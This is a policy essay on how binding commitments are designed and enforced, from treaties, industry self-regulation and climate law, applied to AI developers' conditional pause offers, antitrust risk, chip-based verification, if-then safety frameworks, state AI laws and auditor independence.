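Substitutes made it cheaper to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation, but in 1986 it said it could develop replacements in about five years if there were a market for them. The expected rules helped create that market, so the substitutes were partly a result of the treaty. Members have now phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals. But as Barrett pointed out, the industrial countries had a strong interest in a ban anyway, so we can't attribute the whole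 phase-out to the treaty's design.

| Part of the protocol | Would it transfer to carbon dioxide? | Would it transfer to advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework first | Yes, governments agreed one in 1992 | Yes, AI summits already play this role |
| Threshold for taking effect | Yes, Paris had one | Yes, and few developers would be needed, but some are Chinese |
| Trade restrictions | Only partly, since most goods involve emissions | Possibly, since few firms can make advanced chips |
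| Payments | Yes, but the sums are far larger | Possibly, as access to chips or models |
| Tightening by vote | Hard, since energy affects the whole economy | Useful, because technical limits go out of date quickly |
| Substitutes | Increasingly, with cheap solar power and batteries | Not yet for the most capable models |

For AI, the most promising incentive is access to advanced chips, which a club could sell only to countries that accept its limits. Countries that join would have to be able to buy the chips, but Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If China will be denied the chips whether or not it cooperates, the controls give it no reason to join.

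### Can AI companies legally agree to slow down?

In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic discussed the danger of AI systems that design their own successors and wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, contrasts this offer with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked all AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. Felstead thinks no company could be confident the others would follow. Amodei, by contrast, says he rejected the idea at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from extra time with them.

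Felstead describes a conditional pause scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and pauses if a model fails. Other developers are told and pause work on similar models, and they all resume once they have dealt with the danger. This is close to an if-then commitment that one company's test results can trigger for everyone.

Competitors who agree to hold back a product face a legal problem because they look like a cartel. American courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without considering any justification. Felstead argues that they could treat a formal pause agreement the same way. Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an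 engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the association's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

The most effective design also carries the most legal risk. If each company decides alone to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn, but the companies have no assurance that their rivals will follow. Promises, notifications, checks and penalties provide that assurance, but a plaintiff could use each of them as evidence of a conspiracy. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor, though one company's failed test would still hold back its rivals' products.

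On 18 September, six days after the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slower pace, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged illegal agreement to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. They cite the employees' July letter as evidence that coordination began earlier. They do not object to any company slowing down on its own. Publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is weak evidence of a deal, but defending such a case is expensive, and a company that loses pays three times the damage.

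Regulators have mostly been skeptical of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

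Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle than the companies suggest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. Joint safety research is also easier to defend than a pause, and an earlier Lawfare article suggests that regulators could issue guidance promising to judge good-faith research under the rule of reason.

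Felstead notes that a law requiring companies to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. So antitrust can explain why a company has not signed a private pact with its rivals, but not why it opposes a law that would bind them all.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Verification would have to catch cheating without revealing how rivals' models work, just as the missile sensor under the INF Treaty had to catch cheating without giving away secrets. Most proposals focus on computing because training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips.

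| Method | What it can show | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Whether staff follow the rules | In use at Anthropic |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are | Usable now |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Optional software exists |
| Training records that inspectors can rerun | Whether chips trained the declared model | Research |

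Scientific American notes that the massive infrastructure behind leading AI systems makes a slowdown harder to monitor. The infrastructure's size also makes it harder to hide, since the largest sites use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can show that a data centre exists but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

A location check measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Nvidia built location software in 2025 that helps detect smuggling, but it is optional, and an owner who wants to hide a chip has no reason to turn it on.

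Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors can check what the chips compute. The developer would hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. They would only need to check a sample of the chips. If a company diverted 1 per cent of its chips to a secret project, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. But inspectors need a complete list of chips to sample from, and the chips need security features that their owner can't disable. In its June offer, Anthropic still treated reliable verification as something to be built, and no agreement on AI yet depends on checks of this kind.

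Mature hardware checks could help to enforce a ban on training above a certain size, but even they couldn't show whether a company was using a new model for AI research, because that depends on what people ask the model to do. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check this use, so for the waits Amodei proposes, people inside the companies matter more than new hardware. Anthropic's evaluators have begun work, but a company considering a joint slowdown would need evaluators inside its rivals too, including those in China. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of inspections.

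### Can a condition become a permanent excuse?

The psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus thought Anthropic's June offer was a way of getting attention before its share sale. He called the pause "an option they don't actually plan to take" in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

The worry applies to any conditional promise, because whoever makes it doesn't have to act until others meet the condition. Someone who sets an impossible condition can appear willing forever, so the condition itself is evidence of how willing they are. If the ten companies' costs are as described, a company gains by adopting as soon as three others will. One that insists on all nine others might be engaged in ordinary bargaining, holding out for a gain of 20 instead of 2. But it would also gain 12 if four others adopted without it, so a free rider would set the same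 condition.

Anthropic's condition was demanding and imprecise. It required several well-funded companies in several countries to stop on the same terms, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described this as an extremely complex form of arms control. There is good reason to be demanding, because less careful developers might otherwise catch up. But Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and it left those questions for later talks, so nobody can yet prove that the condition has been met.

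A company's efforts to help others meet its condition are better evidence. Anthropic gave up much less by letting in evaluators before its rivals did than it would by pausing, but a company that wanted its condition to remain unmet would have had little reason to make verification easier.

Anthropic's position in November was harder to reconcile with its offer. Amodei wrote that he still thought a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A company can want the option to pause without wanting to use it yet, but rivals could not now be sure that Anthropic would pause if they met the June condition.

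## Which designs keep a promise from being dropped when it falls due?

Even if everyone signs, a signatory can still back out of its promise or rewrite it when it falls due. The evidence favours promises that outsiders can check and that leave a signatory worse off if it breaks them than if it keeps them. Dates, thresholds and independent advisers can help too, mainly by making it harder to break a promise unnoticed.

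### Treaties with penalties

In 2022 the global health researcher Steven Hoffman and colleagues pooled 224 studies of the effects of international treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect overall. Within those five fields the team compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results.

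Checking may achieve little by itself, as the example of the ten companies shows. A company that breaks its promise to adopt the safety measure while the others keep theirs gains 7. The company still gains from the breach unless the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than 7. If everyone sees the breach but nobody punishes it, the company keeps the full 7. A penalty of 8 is enough if detection is certain, but if inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 14.

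The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement as something to examine, so the comparison was planned. But governments may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already want to work, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. The team also converted every result to a Z-statistic, the effect divided by its standard error, which is a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 scores 4, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 scores 2. A high score means that an effect is unlikely to be zero, but the effect may still be small.

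Treaties also looked more effective in studies that measured their effects from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. Von Stein's work on the IMF offers an explanation less favorable to treaties, that governments sign after they have already changed their behavior.

Non-binding codes have a similar record. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted one to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers whom poorer countries needed. According to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, most informants in four rich countries reported that the code had not significantly changed policy, both eleven months and four years after its adoption.

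### Industry schemes without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and a decade in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A company could have met the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

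In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. No model showed that membership helped. In the simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies or plants, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990.

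Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme did more for non-members, by drawing critics' attention to them.

The nuclear power industry's scheme seems to have worked better. Its institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the industry also had few companies and little competition, so the regulator may not explain all of the difference. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that the chemical association later replaced its codes and added a security programme with outside verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King says that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that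 the more successful ones often use third-party checks.

American electric utilities joined the Climate Challenge programme between 1995 and 1999. Each promised the Department of Energy that it would limit its greenhouse gas emissions by 2000, chose its own target, and could leave "without penalty". The industry hoped to show that a law was unnecessary. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared 62 utilities that joined at the launch, 21 that joined later and 49 that stayed out. The early joiners cut their emissions per unit of electricity more than the outsiders did. The late joiners did not, and neither did the members as a whole.

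Before signing, the late joiners had spent even less on pollution control than the utilities that never joined. Some may have signed to avoid embarrassment, since one campaign group had named Virginia Power among the worst polluters partly for failing to join. The early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states, and may have cut emissions because of that pressure rather than the promise. The estimated effect is also hard to believe, since it implies that joining early would take an average utility from 0.69 to 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour by 2000, a fall of 70 per cent.

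Close monitoring seems to help ensure that promises are kept. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators heavily monitored both them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. An explicit threat may attract sites that only want to escape a penalty, whereas routine inspection continues after they have signed.

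Londono sees the White House accord on AI as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Like Responsible Care in its early years, the accord has no penalties, though it calls for outside auditors from the start.

### Dated steps

A promise for 2050 falls due after most of the people who made it will have left office. Interim deadlines bring the first test forward to a time when voters or shareholders can still blame those people for failing it. These deadlines also leave less room for present bias, because postponing this year's step is a visible breach.

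Governments are likely to revise steps that are too steep, as Scotland's did. Scotland had annual emissions targets in law, and in 2019 it raised its 2030 target to a 75 per cent cut from 1990 levels. By early 2024 it had missed eight of the previous twelve annual targets, and its official advisers said the 2030 target was no longer credible. The government dropped the 2030 target that April, and parliament later replaced the annual targets with five-year limits.

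The annual dates had revealed the shortfall six years before the target fell due. Abandoning the target angered the Scottish Greens, the governing party's partners, and helped bring down their power-sharing deal. The first minister resigned less than two weeks after the announcement, but the political damage didn't save the target.

### If-then commitments and who judges them

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky recommends that AI developers make if-then commitments, partly because people who disagree about a danger can still agree on what to do if it appears.

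A promise to stop work on a model if it crosses a threshold is easy to make and hard to keep because the company bears the cost only if that happens. Suppose stopping would cost a company 100, and the company thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it will ever have to. When it signs, the promise has an expected cost of 2. Once a model crosses the threshold, the cost is 100, and a company that signed because the expected cost was low has a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. In most AI safety frameworks, the company itself makes that judgement.

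In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. OpenAI may have sincerely read the rule that way, but it had also written the rule, tested the model and interpreted the result.

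The default for unclear results matters as much as who judges them. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its tests could not rule out the danger. If the rule had required safeguards only when tests proved the danger, the same results would not have triggered them.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any remaining member could start the return of UN sanctions without Iran's consent. Once a member reported Iran for serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025 and the UN restored the sanctions a month later, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Restoring the sanctions punished Iran but didn't bring it back to the deal's limits. A neutral body would probably have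 to control a similar mechanism for AI, since a company could use it to hold up a competitor.

### Automatic escalation

The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow for employees who meant to save for retirement but kept putting it off. The plan saves part of each pay rise until contributions reach a limit or the employee opts out.

Suppose someone earns 40,000 dollars, saves 3.5 per cent and takes home 38,600 before tax. A 3.5 per cent rise brings the salary to 41,400. If the saving rate goes up to 6.5 per cent at the same time, take-home pay is 38,709, slightly more than before, so the employee sees no cut.

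*Save More Tomorrow* (2004) reports the first trial, which offered the plan to employees who had turned down advice to save more immediately. Of these, 78 per cent joined, and 80 per cent of those who joined were still in the plan after the fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent in 40 months. Colleagues who had taken the advice went from 4.4 to about 9 per cent and stayed there. The more reluctant savers ended up saving more, though the company didn't assign people to the plan at random.

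Automatic enrolment in retirement savings plans works largely through inertia. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes a large American company where enrolling new employees by default raised participation from 37 to 86 per cent. The long-run gains look much smaller. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed nine company plans and took account of people who opt out, change jobs or withdraw their savings. It estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6 per cent of income, and that automatic escalation by default adds another 0.3 per cent.

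Governments have tried the same device with taxes. France's carbon tax was 44.60 euros a tonne in 2018, and the law already scheduled yearly increases to 86.20 euros by 2022. After the *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vests") protests began that autumn, the government froze the tax at its 2018 level. A saver keeps the money and can leave the plan quietly, while a driver gets only a tiny share of a carbon tax's benefit and can escape the tax only by changing the policy for everyone. Unlike the savings plan, the French schedule also raised a visible price without tying it to increases in income.

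### An independent adviser: the UK Climate Change Act

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008, which MPs approved by 463 votes to 3, combines several of these designs. It required an 80 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, which Theresa May's government raised to net zero in 2019. Governments must set five-year emissions limits, called carbon budgets, about twelve years in advance, so each budget mostly binds later governments. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the limits and reports to Parliament on progress every year, and ministers must respond.

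Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level. The recession after 2008 made the early budgets easier to meet, and much of the fall came from replacing coal power, which governments also had other reasons to do. The Climate Change Committee can't make ministers act, and in 2024 it found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed by 2030.

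Courts have enforced the duty to plan. In 2022 the High Court ruled the government's net-zero strategy unlawful, partly because officials hadn't told the minister that the policies they could quantify would deliver only 95 per cent of the required emissions cuts. In 2024 the court ruled the replacement plan unlawful because the minister had approved it on the mistaken assumption that every policy would deliver in full. The government published a third plan in October 2025. Campaigners twice forced the government to show its calculations, but the judges didn't order any particular policy or emissions cut.

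The Act's weakness is that Parliament can repeal it by a simple majority. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, although her party had backed the Act in 2008 and strengthened it in government. May called the plan a catastrophic mistake. Reform UK, which led the polls for much of 2025, also wants to abandon net zero. The Act has outlasted several changes of prime minister, but Parliament's near-unanimous support in 2008 probably protected it better than its legal text does.

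### Charging for revision or exit

A modest exit cost can be enough when present bias is the problem. The government in the earlier example agreed to a measure costing 10 and bringing 16 a year later, then backed out because going ahead was worth −2 to it once the cost arrived. If backing out cost 3, it would go ahead. The charge wouldn't deter it from signing, because at that point it expects to keep its word. If the measure turned out to cost 20, the government would pay the 3 and leave, which is sensible because the measure would cost more than it is worth.

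The same charge would not stop a free rider among the ten companies, which gains 7 by breaking the promise. The charge also works only if someone collects it. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when staying was expensive and leaving was free.

Delaying when a weaker rule takes effect can achieve some of what a fine for weakening it would. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before it had to meet that standard. If a company's framework applied a weaker rule only to models whose training began at least six months after the change, the company could still correct mistakes but couldn't loosen a rule for a model that was about to trigger it. Nobody would have to collect a fine, though someone would still have to stop the company from removing the delay.

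### What three state laws make enforceable

American states have begun to provide the outside enforcement that the companies' frameworks lacked. The table lists the main duties of large frontier developers, which California and New York define as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
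| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

The New York terms come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of these companies (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

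SB 53 requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests for them and protects its model weights. It also forbids materially false statements about those risks or about whether the company is following its framework. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or require a company to stop at one. A company can raise a threshold or delete a safeguard as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This requirement should expose quiet revisions like those Steven Adler found at OpenAI, but it doesn't prevent them. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally.

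Anthropic had also separated the two kinds of promise, publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeping its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Any company has reason to do the same, because a law that binds companies to whatever they write gives them a reason to promise less. Downs and colleagues saw the same danger in judging treaties by how well governments comply with them.

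The fines are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation is 1 million dollars, which Anthropic took in every 38 minutes at its February 2026 rate of about 14 billion dollars a year. A company deciding whether to delay a major launch would hardly notice such a fine, though it would care more about a public finding that it had lied about safety. The laws are therefore better suited to making companies disclose what they do than to making them give up a product.

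### Who picks and pays the auditors?

An outside audit helps only if the auditor is free to report bad news. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could meet its commitment by hiring a firm to examine a narrow set of controls, or by hiring one that helped design them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful ones.

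Both writers have a commercial interest, since Schellman sells AI assurance and strict qualifications would keep competitors out. Still, anyone can check the gap they describe by reading the accord.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly chose about half of 473 eligible plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). In the new system, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

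Under the old system, auditors reported an implausible number of plants just below the legal limit. Under the new one, they were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants polluted less. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of pay and repeat checks. It is also easier to re-measure smoke from a chimney than to repeat a judgement about whether an AI model might deceive its developers.

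Financial auditing offers a compromise. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress let listed companies keep hiring their own auditors but gave the choice to independent directors, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the same client, and created a regulator to inspect the audit firms. The accord provides for independent directors to receive the auditors' reports, but it includes no inspector of auditors and no common fund to pay the auditors. Under it, a company that disliked its auditor's report could hire a different firm the following year.
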